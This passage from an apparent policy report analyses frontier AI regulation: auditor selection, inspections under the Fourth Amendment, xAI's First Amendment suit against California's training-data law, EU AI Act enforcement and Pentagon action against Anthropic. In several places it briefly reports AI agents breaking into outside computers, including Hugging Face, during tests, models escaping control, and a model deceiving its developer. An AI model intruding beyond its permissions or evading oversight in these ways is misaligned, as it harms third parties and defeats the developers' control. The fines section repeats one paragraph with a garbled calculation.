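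Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. The people who understand frontier models often move between developers, evaluators and government. Among the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, for example, Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, Ball at OpenAI, and Michael Chen at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports under SB 53. Such connections don't imply bad faith, and a rule that excluded everyone who has them could leave very few qualified auditors.

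From 2028, the Illinois law will require a large developer that dismisses its auditor to find another. This solves one problem with voluntary evaluation, under which Anthropic, for example, could end METR's access and have no evaluator.

### When a state may send inspectors

A state might prefer to send its own inspectors because, unlike private auditors, they don't depend on the company for business. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, also protects business premises and records. The leading Supreme Court cases involve much more ordinary businesses than AI laboratories.

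In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court ruled for the owner. But the Court made such warrants fairly easy to get. An inspector does not need evidence that a business has broken the law if the business was chosen under a neutral plan, such as a schedule based on type of industry. The inspector can also get a warrant without telling the owner beforehand, so surprise visits remain possible.

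The Court makes an exception to the warrant requirement for "closely regulated" businesses. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld a warrantless search of a Brooklyn junkyard in which police found stolen vehicles, and it set three conditions for laws that allow such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must limit their time, place and scope tightly enough to substitute for a warrant.

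Frontier developers probably do not fall under the exception for closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because a hotel could not ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing punishment for refusing. The majority noted that the Court had treated only four industries as closely regulated: alcohol, guns, mining and junkyards. The Court was plainly reluctant to lengthen that list, and no state regulated frontier developers closely before 2026, though a state could argue that frontier AI is at least as dangerous as some industries on it.

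A legislature can work within these rules by letting inspectors seek a warrant under a published schedule, or demand records by subpoena and give the company a few days to object to a judge. In *Patel*, the Supreme Court also suggested that officers who suspected a hotel would tamper with its register could guard it until a judge ruled. An AI law could similarly require a developer to preserve its logs during a dispute, which would be useful where a model might alter them. Private auditors raise fewer Fourth Amendment problems because the amendment restricts the government, though a court might treat an auditor as the state's agent if officials directed the search.

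### Federal challenges to state laws

The Trump administration has objected to the states regulating AI at all. In December 2025 the President ordered the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026).

The order did not invalidate any state law. A state law gives way to the Constitution, an act of Congress or an agency regulation authorised by Congress, but not to a President's objection alone. The task force therefore needs a legal argument, and the order suggested arguing that state AI laws unlawfully regulate interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations pre-empt them.

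The commerce argument rests on the Constitution's grant of power over interstate trade to Congress. Courts infer that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade far more than its own interests justify. SB 53 looks fairly safe, even though it affects models used nationwide, because it treats developers from every state alike. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The argument would be stronger if states imposed conflicting duties, so New York and Illinois had good reason to copy California's definitions.

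The argument from existing regulations is weaker still, because the federal government has no comprehensive law on frontier AI. In September 2025 the Federal Communications Commission suggested that it might use its authority to displace state AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed this, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). The commission would have to show that Congress gave it the power to decide who may regulate AI models along with its authority over communications networks.

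In April 2026 the Justice Department made a different argument in Colorado, when it joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a state law on algorithmic discrimination. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument would be of little use against SB 53, which has no rules about discrimination. A free-speech claim against SB 53's publication duties would be more plausible.

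The state laws leave some room for a federal replacement. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. California may also accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reporting, and Illinois extends this option to audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The White House Accord probably would not count, because it is voluntary.

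## The free-speech challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to describe the data they trained it on. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued three days before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It argued that the First Amendment protects a company from having to publish facts about its product. If the courts agree, California, New York and Illinois could have trouble defending their frontier AI laws, which also depend on companies publishing information.

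AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems made available to Californians since the start of 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website, covering twelve topics. These include who owns the data, whether the developer bought or licensed them, roughly how much there is and when the developer collected them. The summary must also explain how the data serve the system's purpose and whether they include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's model Grok trained on her drawings. A summary might name a source she could check, but the law does not require a searchable list of works.

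The law exempts systems used only for security, for operating aircraft or for federal national security. It gives nobody the power to stop a model and sets no penalty of its own. The attorney general would probably have to sue under California's general unfair-competition law, which allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

### What xAI argued

*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked a federal court to suspend the law, AB 2013, while the case continued. xAI argued that freedom of speech includes the freedom not to speak, even when the government wants only facts. It called AB 2013 a content-based rule because the law tells developers which subjects to write about.

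xAI also accused California of favouring a viewpoint. An analysis prepared for the state senate said the disclosures would help people identify bias in AI, and xAI argued that California was trying to change its models' answers by exposing the data behind them. The company saw further evidence of favouritism in the law's exemptions, which include one for aircraft software. That argument seems weak, since such an exemption hardly shows a preference for anyone's opinions.

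xAI had a more practical objection too. It said that consumers care about how well a model works and that only competitors could make use of the details. It already published test results for its models, including tests for political bias. Finally, it argued that the law was too vague to follow, because a developer could not tell whether a "high-level summary" meant 100 words or 100 pages. It had posted a limited disclosure as a precaution, but feared that the state would find it inadequate.

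### Three tests for compelled disclosure

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out for legislators the three tests American courts use to review compelled disclosure. Which test a court applies often determines the outcome of the case.

- Under strict scrutiny, a court asks whether the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This is the usual test for a law that dictates what someone must say, and few laws pass it.
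- Under *Central Hudson* (1980), a court asks whether the law directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary. This intermediate test comes from a case about a New York ban on advertisements that promoted the use of electricity.
- Under *Zauderer* (1985), a court asks whether the disclosure is "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to the government's interest, and not unjustified or unduly burdensome. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to mention it.

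*Central Hudson* and *Zauderer* apply only to commercial speech, so California first had to show that a training-data summary was commercial speech. Advertisements are the standard example, but courts have also included facts that help people decide whether to buy a product. If California succeeded, it would do much better under *Zauderer* than under *Central Hudson*. A court applying *Zauderer* might accept that buyers could reasonably use the information, while a court applying *Central Hudson* might ask for evidence that the summaries helped buyers and that a shorter list would not be enough.

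### How the lenient test narrowed

Until recently, courts usually applied *Zauderer* to factual disclosures by businesses. That began to change with *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates (NIFLA) v. Becerra* (2018). California had required clinics run by opponents of abortion to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court ruled five to four for the clinics, holding that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

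*NIFLA* gave companies a new way to attack disclosure laws, but the Court said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. In its motion, xAI presents *NIFLA* as a strict-scrutiny case, but the Court did not need to apply strict scrutiny because it held that the notice would fail even intermediate scrutiny.

In 2024 the Ninth Circuit went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a case brought by Musk's social media company. A California law required large platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, racism, misinformation and radicalisation. A lower court had upheld the law under *Zauderer*. The appeals court held that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, because they required companies to take positions on divisive political questions. It suggested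 that the state could still make a platform publish its existing policies.

The Ninth Circuit also blocked a rule that made online businesses assess the risks their services posed to children, reasoning that it forced them to give opinions. In 2019 the court let Berkeley require a notice about radiation from mobile phones, but judges have since blocked cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods. Although the cancer-warning cases had little to do with politics, the judges treated scientific disagreement as the kind of controversy that keeps *Zauderer* from applying.

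### The district court's ruling

Judge Jesus Bernal of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California denied xAI's request on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his order. He found that AB 2013 probably regulated commercial speech, because people could use the summaries to choose between models, for example by checking whether a model had been trained on medical data. xAI had quoted a remark about biased data, but it came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and nothing in the law itself required developers to change their models' answers.

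Bernal was inclined to think the disclosures were factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* except to correct misleading advertising. He thought it "strains credulity" to claim that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he left open whether the summaries would help with important decisions, and whether California had asked for more than it needed. He wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its free-speech claim, but to get an injunction it had to show that it was likely to win.

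The vagueness claim failed for similar reasons. Bernal noted that the law followed the phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list, and that xAI had no trouble using the word "dataset", which it called unclear, throughout its own complaint. He thought later evidence might change the result.

An injunction ruling of this kind leaves AB 2013 in force while the two sides gather evidence, but it does not establish that the law is constitutional. The useful evidence would be about whether people use the summaries. California would have a much better answer to *Central Hudson* if it could show that customers, or the reviewers they rely on, had chosen models partly on the basis of the summaries. Surveys showing that nobody used the summaries would help xAI.

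### The appeal

xAI appealed and told the Ninth Circuit that Bernal's decision was "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The state replied in July that the law regulated "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that California and its supporters want a more lenient test than Bernal used, while xAI wants strict scrutiny.

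On 9 November, just before the hearing in xAI's case, the Ninth Circuit decided a challenge to two California climate disclosure laws. It allowed the state to make companies report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But it temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Legal 500's *California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) adds that the court found the blocked requirements likely unconstitutional.

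The panel in xAI's case heard argument on 18 November and seemed sceptical of the company's position. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges cited the climate decision and an earlier one upholding a law on drug prices. Judges' questions don't reliably predict their votes, and the court had published no decision by 28 November. It could also rule for California without choosing between the two lenient tests, which would leave other states unsure which one applies.

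### Five disclosure duties compared

The rulings suggest that a state can more easily defend a law that requires companies to disclose facts than one that requires them to disclose judgements. Sokhansanj and Arnold see this pattern in the cases but say that it is not a formal rule. The climate decision fits it fairly well, since a company can calculate its emissions from its fuel and electricity bills but has to make a forecast to describe its financial risk. The analysis below, which is not settled law, applies the pattern to five duties that a state might impose on Larkfield, the invented company with the hacking-capable model.

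Requiring Larkfield to name its dataset sources is probably the public disclosure safest from constitutional challenge. Larkfield knows what the sources are, the information concerns a product it sells, and it need not say whether the sources are good or bad. Bernal's order supports treating this disclosure as commercial speech. The remaining risks are that a court might find the list too detailed to help consumers, or that the list might reveal a trade secret.

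A requirement to publish an existing safety framework should also be fairly safe constitutionally, because *X Corp.* did not rule out laws that require companies to publish policies they already have. It becomes less safe if the state decides what the framework must cover, as SB 53 does, because Larkfield might then have to write about a danger it considers imaginary. Such a document also may not count as commercial speech. AB 2013 is about helping customers choose, whereas a safety framework deals with catastrophes that might kill people who aren't customers. A state could argue that buyers care about safety too, as car buyers do, but the connection to a purchase is weaker.

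A requirement to disclose a company's own judgement of risk is much more open to a free-speech challenge. If Larkfield had to say how likely its model was to contribute to a catastrophe, it could cite the children's case and argue that the state was forcing it to give an opinion. The state might reply that securities law has long required listed companies to describe the risks to their business. It might also win under strict scrutiny, because preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, but it would have to explain why a narrower duty, such as publishing test results, would not work. A result such as "the model broke into 14 of 20 test networks" is a fact, not an opinion about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

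A required statement about bias is the hardest disclosure for the state to defend. People disagree about whether a dataset is biased because they disagree about what a fair one would contain, and a company that had to use the state's definition would be taking a side. *X Corp.* is a similar case. xAI already publishes tests for political bias, but that does not help the state much because the company chose the tests and the wording. A state could instead ask for the share of the training text in each language and let readers decide whether the mixture was fair.

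Requiring Larkfield to report incidents only to the government, in confidence, does not by itself avoid the First Amendment. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to the risk reports in the children's case even though they were confidential. In 2021 the Supreme Court stopped California from collecting the names of charities' major donors, although the state had promised to keep them private. A duty to report incidents is still probably among the safest duties if it covers only what happened, when, and which model was involved. The government needs those facts to respond, and makers of drugs and medical devices have long had to report similar ones. SB 53 is a little less safe than it could be, because a developer that catches a model deceiving it must judge whether the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. A factual trigger, such as any unauthorised access to an outside computer,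 would be easier to defend and would also have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

### Trade secrets as property

xAI also argued that, under the Takings Clause, California could not make it reveal trade secrets without paying for them. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner tries to keep secret. xAI said that its dataset sources, their sizes and its methods of cleaning the data all qualified, and that publication would destroy their value.

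Its leading precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Companies that wanted to sell a pesticide had to send research data to the EPA, which could use the data to assess a competitor's product. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, but that whether the government had taken them depended on what the company could reasonably expect. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute promised to protect data that a company marked as trade secrets, so breaking that promise could be a taking. From 1978, the law openly allowed the agency to use and disclose much of the data, so Monsanto could not reasonably expect otherwise and had no takings claim for such use of data it submitted after that.

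Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that a regulation can amount to a taking if it wipes out the property's whole economic value, or if it fails a looser test that weighs the loss of value, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Musser found only one case in which a court had struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets. That statute was a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients, and the two judges in the majority disagreed about which test it failed.

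The claim looks stronger for xAI's older models. The company released Grok-1 in November 2023, before legislators introduced AB 2013, but it released Grok-4 about ten months after the governor signed the law. By then it could hardly have expected to keep the required facts secret. However, Monsanto had received permission to sell a dangerous product in return for its data. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court refused to treat ordinary selling as a government benefit of that kind, and xAI could argue that offering a chatbot to Californians is also ordinary selling. A state might therefore find it easier to obtain trade secrets through a licensing scheme than through a transparency law alone, because a licence is a clearer benefit.

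Bernal did not have to settle any of this, because xAI had not shown that the required summary would reveal a trade secret. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. A company cannot easily prove it has a secret without revealing it, but a court can accept evidence under seal.

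Later laws may require more detail, and Musser expects AI companies to resist. They depend heavily on trade secrecy because copyright probably does not cover model weights and patents cover few of their improvements. Disclosure can also be dangerous, since someone who knows where a developer gathers its data can plant harmful examples there. Musser suggests that legislators avoid promising secrecy they may not want to keep and let companies seek compensation through arbitration, which makes a court less likely to strike down the whole law. Legislators could also set performance standards, which companies can meet without disclosing anything about their data.

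### Control of speech or consumer protection

The case for strict review is that a government can influence what people say by deciding what they must report. Suppose a governor who thought chatbots were hostile to his party signed a law requiring every developer to report annually on the political bias in its data. The law would not ban any answers, but Larkfield might drop sources the governor disliked in order to avoid an investigation. xAI's motion warned that AB 2013 could have this effect. The danger is remote when a company must disclose only when it collected its data, but it is real for the reports in *X Corp.* Judges cannot count on every future legislature to require only dates and quantities.

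The case against it is that much ordinary consumer protection requires companies to disclose facts, such as lists of ingredients. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in *NIFLA*, warned that almost any disclosure law makes someone deliver a particular message, so the majority's reasoning could threaten most of them. The exclusion of controversial facts is a particular problem for AI. Experts disagree about its dangers partly because developers hold most of the evidence, and a company could cite that disagreement as a reason not to release the evidence. Companies have grounds to seek injunctions even under Bernal's intermediate test. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for a group that supports California, told Transformer that such cases could cause laws to be paused and restarted unpredictably while models improve.

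Not all free-speech advocates side with xAI. The Knight Institute, which works on the First Amendment, supported the law in a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It argued that a few large companies control what the public can learn about AI systems. Listeners also have an interest in free speech, and customers who know what went into a model can better judge its answers.

Courts could largely address both concerns by applying *Zauderer* to facts about a company's own product and strict scrutiny to statements on contested political questions. They would then uphold requirements to publish training-data summaries and strike down most requirements to make statements about bias. Risk assessments would remain difficult because they concern the company's own product but consist largely of opinion. Requiring only test results may not be enough, since the public may not be able to tell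 from them how dangerous the developer thinks its model is.

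## The EU's enforcement of rules for general-purpose AI

A developer can release a general-purpose AI model in the European Union without anyone's approval, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can make the developer withdraw it afterwards. The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the Commission this power, which California's SB 53 does not give regulators, and also requires developers to disclose information. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

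### Duties before and after release

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause harm across the EU. As adopted, it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group. That is a tenth of California's threshold, and the EU sets no minimum revenue. In questions and answers from 2025, the European Commission says it can change the threshold and designate other models based on criteria such as their abilities or number of users.

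Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, wants to sell its hacking-capable model in Europe. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, so officials may hear about it while it is still in training. Larkfield must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* lists biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI acting outside human control among the risks that developers must address.

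Larkfield does not have to wait for a reply before it releases the model. It must give the AI Office its documentation on request, but the Act makes it publish only the training-data summary. The AI Office can therefore learn more than California's officials can, while the public may learn less. The Act also does not set an acceptable level of risk, so Larkfield first decides whether it has done enough, and the AI Office can disagree.

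### From a question to a recall

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as a "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where talks are not enough.

The Commission's first formal step is to request information. Article 91 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, lets it ask for the documents that the developer had to prepare and anything else it needs to assess compliance. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. Larkfield might have to hand over the full results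 of its hacking tests.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do so. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* shows that the Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Office must consult a board of national representatives before evaluating a model.

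The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and lets the Commission demand access to the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model, along with every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs of what the testers do, which would stop the developer from learning the test questions. The Commission sets these terms itself, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated the terms on which they admitted their voluntary evaluators.

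The Commission can then take corrective measures under Article 93. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, it can ask a developer to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the developer beforehand, and if the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding. These measures are formally "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

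In an emergency, if the Commission sees a risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the developer appears on first examination to have broken the Act. This power is the closest the EU comes to blocking a release, although the Commission, unlike a licensing agency, has to take the initiative.

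### The Code of Practice

The Act does not explain in detail how to assess a systemic risk, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can use the Code to show that they are meeting their legal duties.

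Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, sends the AI Office a report on each new model, and usually brings in independent evaluators. It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five.

The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, according to the news site Arab48. xAI signed only the safety chapter in 2025, complaining that other parts would harm innovation and the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

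Meta had a point, at least about outside testing. The Act requires adversarial testing but does not specify that outsiders must do it. That expectation comes mainly from the Code, so a company that signs may take on more than the Act clearly requires. However, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

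A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it fulfils them. The Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 suggest that such a company compare its measures with the Code's and explain the differences, and they warn that it may receive more requests for information. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* describes the guidelines as non-binding. The Commission can take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which puts some pressure on companies to sign, though much less than a legal duty would.

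### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The ceiling on fines is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for a company with a turnover of €100 million. The €15 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so the smaller the company, the larger the ceiling is as a share of its turnover. This could worry a start-up that trains a large open model.

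These fines are maximums. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Even so, a large developer risks far more than SB 53's $1 million per violation. The Act sets higher fines, of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, for practices it bans. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that, since 2 December 2026, these practices have included AI systems for making fake nude images of people without their consent.

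### The first four months

Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their summer hacking incidents before making them public. In Anthropic's case, models had broken into the systems of three organisations. California's officials, by contrast, had not been entitled to a report on the Hugging Face attack.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set of questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models on sale. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries and had not taken part in the informal talks.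 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed the two subjects on 1 September but did not identify the recipients, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

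The AI Office sent the two companies more questions on 6 November. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the Office asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing. A reporting duty is of limited use in such cases, because a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

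Virkkunen described investigations as a possible next step, so "investigating" may have been too strong a word in October. By early December the Commission had not announced any fine or ordered any developer to withdraw a general-purpose model.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The incidents happened during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over the incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

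The Act's text supports arguments on both sides. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into a real company's computers is plainly operating outside the laboratory. But the phrase seems to describe trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not choose to send its agents there. The exemption also protects only models that are not yet on the market. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so the Commission would probably have an easier case over the other.

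Even if the official's reading is right, the Act would apply only after a model had escaped, too late to impose the most useful duty, which is to secure the test environment. Virkkunen has argued that the rules cover a model's whole life. If a court disagreed, EU law would be weakest before release, when Apollo Research thinks some of the worst risks may arise.

### What the developer can demand

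Developers have a right to be heard before the Commission fines them. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. The developer can then see the evidence, but only its outside lawyers and experts can read the unredacted file. If the case against Larkfield relied on documents from its rival Brennock, Larkfield's outside lawyers could read Brennock's secrets but could not share them with Larkfield's engineers. The Commission must also protect the secrets that Larkfield hands over. If it thinks some of them are not confidential, it must give Larkfield a week to object before disclosing them.

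The Act applies a rule from EU product law to corrective measures. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond, but in an urgent case the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterwards.

The principle of proportionality limits what the Commission may order. A measure must suit its purpose and go no further than necessary. If Larkfield could remove the danger by offering the hacking abilities only to vetted security firms, the Commission would struggle to justify a recall.

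The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A developer first brings its case to the General Court, the lower of the Court's two levels. If the developer challenges a withdrawal order, the judges can annul the Commission's decision but cannot replace it with a measure of their own. The decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. The strictest *Freedman* safeguard does the reverse by requiring the government to go to court first.

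Judicial review in the EU can be effective but very slow. In 2009 the Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion for breaking competition law. The General Court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice confirmed the annulment in 2024. An AI company that won after such a delay would get its fine back, but a model wrongly kept off the market for even two years would probably be worthless.

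### Complaints from industry and from critics

In April, CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, criticised the draft procedural rules for giving developers only 14 days to answer preliminary findings. It asked for four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases. The final rules allow at least 21 days. The association also called the Commission's access to models unlimited and disproportionate. The final rules require access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", but keep the long list of what the Commission may demand. They also let developers object that an expert is not independent, which the draft did not.

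The Commission kept its position on interim measures, which are emergency orders. CCIA Europe argued that the Act allows them only against AI systems, meaning finished products, and not against the models inside them, and that the Commission cannot give itself a new power through procedural rules. This may be the association's best legal argument. The Commission can answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, but that article doesn't mention acting on a prima facie finding. The association also worried about turning off logs, which companies use to detect intruders. The final rule permits turning them off only as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

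Other critics doubt that the AI Office can use its powers well. Before those powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work*. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The EU has since added 38 people to the office and opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. It is also building secure facilities where it can test advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those are ready, the office will depend heavily on information from developers.

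A recall would be difficult even with more staff, because European businesses build products on these models and withdrawing a popular one could disrupt thousands of companies that had done nothing wrong. A developer that knows this may not take the threat of a recall very seriously. The Commission could more credibly threaten to restrict a single dangerous ability or to block a new model before customers depend on it, but to block a model in time it would need to act within days of learning about the danger.

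## Two federal actions against Anthropic in 2026

The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but only by following the steps in the AI Act. No American statute sets out such a power over frontier models. In 2026 the Trump administration twice restricted Anthropic's models using laws passed for other purposes. In March the Pentagon excluded the company from military work as a supply-chain risk. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company then withdrew both models for all users.

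### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or block prohibited uses.

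In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

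The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier having any say over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also said one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon the company did not object to that use. A commander has good reason not to want to call a software company during a battle, but the Pentagon could have avoided the problem by buying from another supplier.

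On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might force it to provide Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods that national defence needs. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designations are dated 3 March.

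### Two designations and two courts

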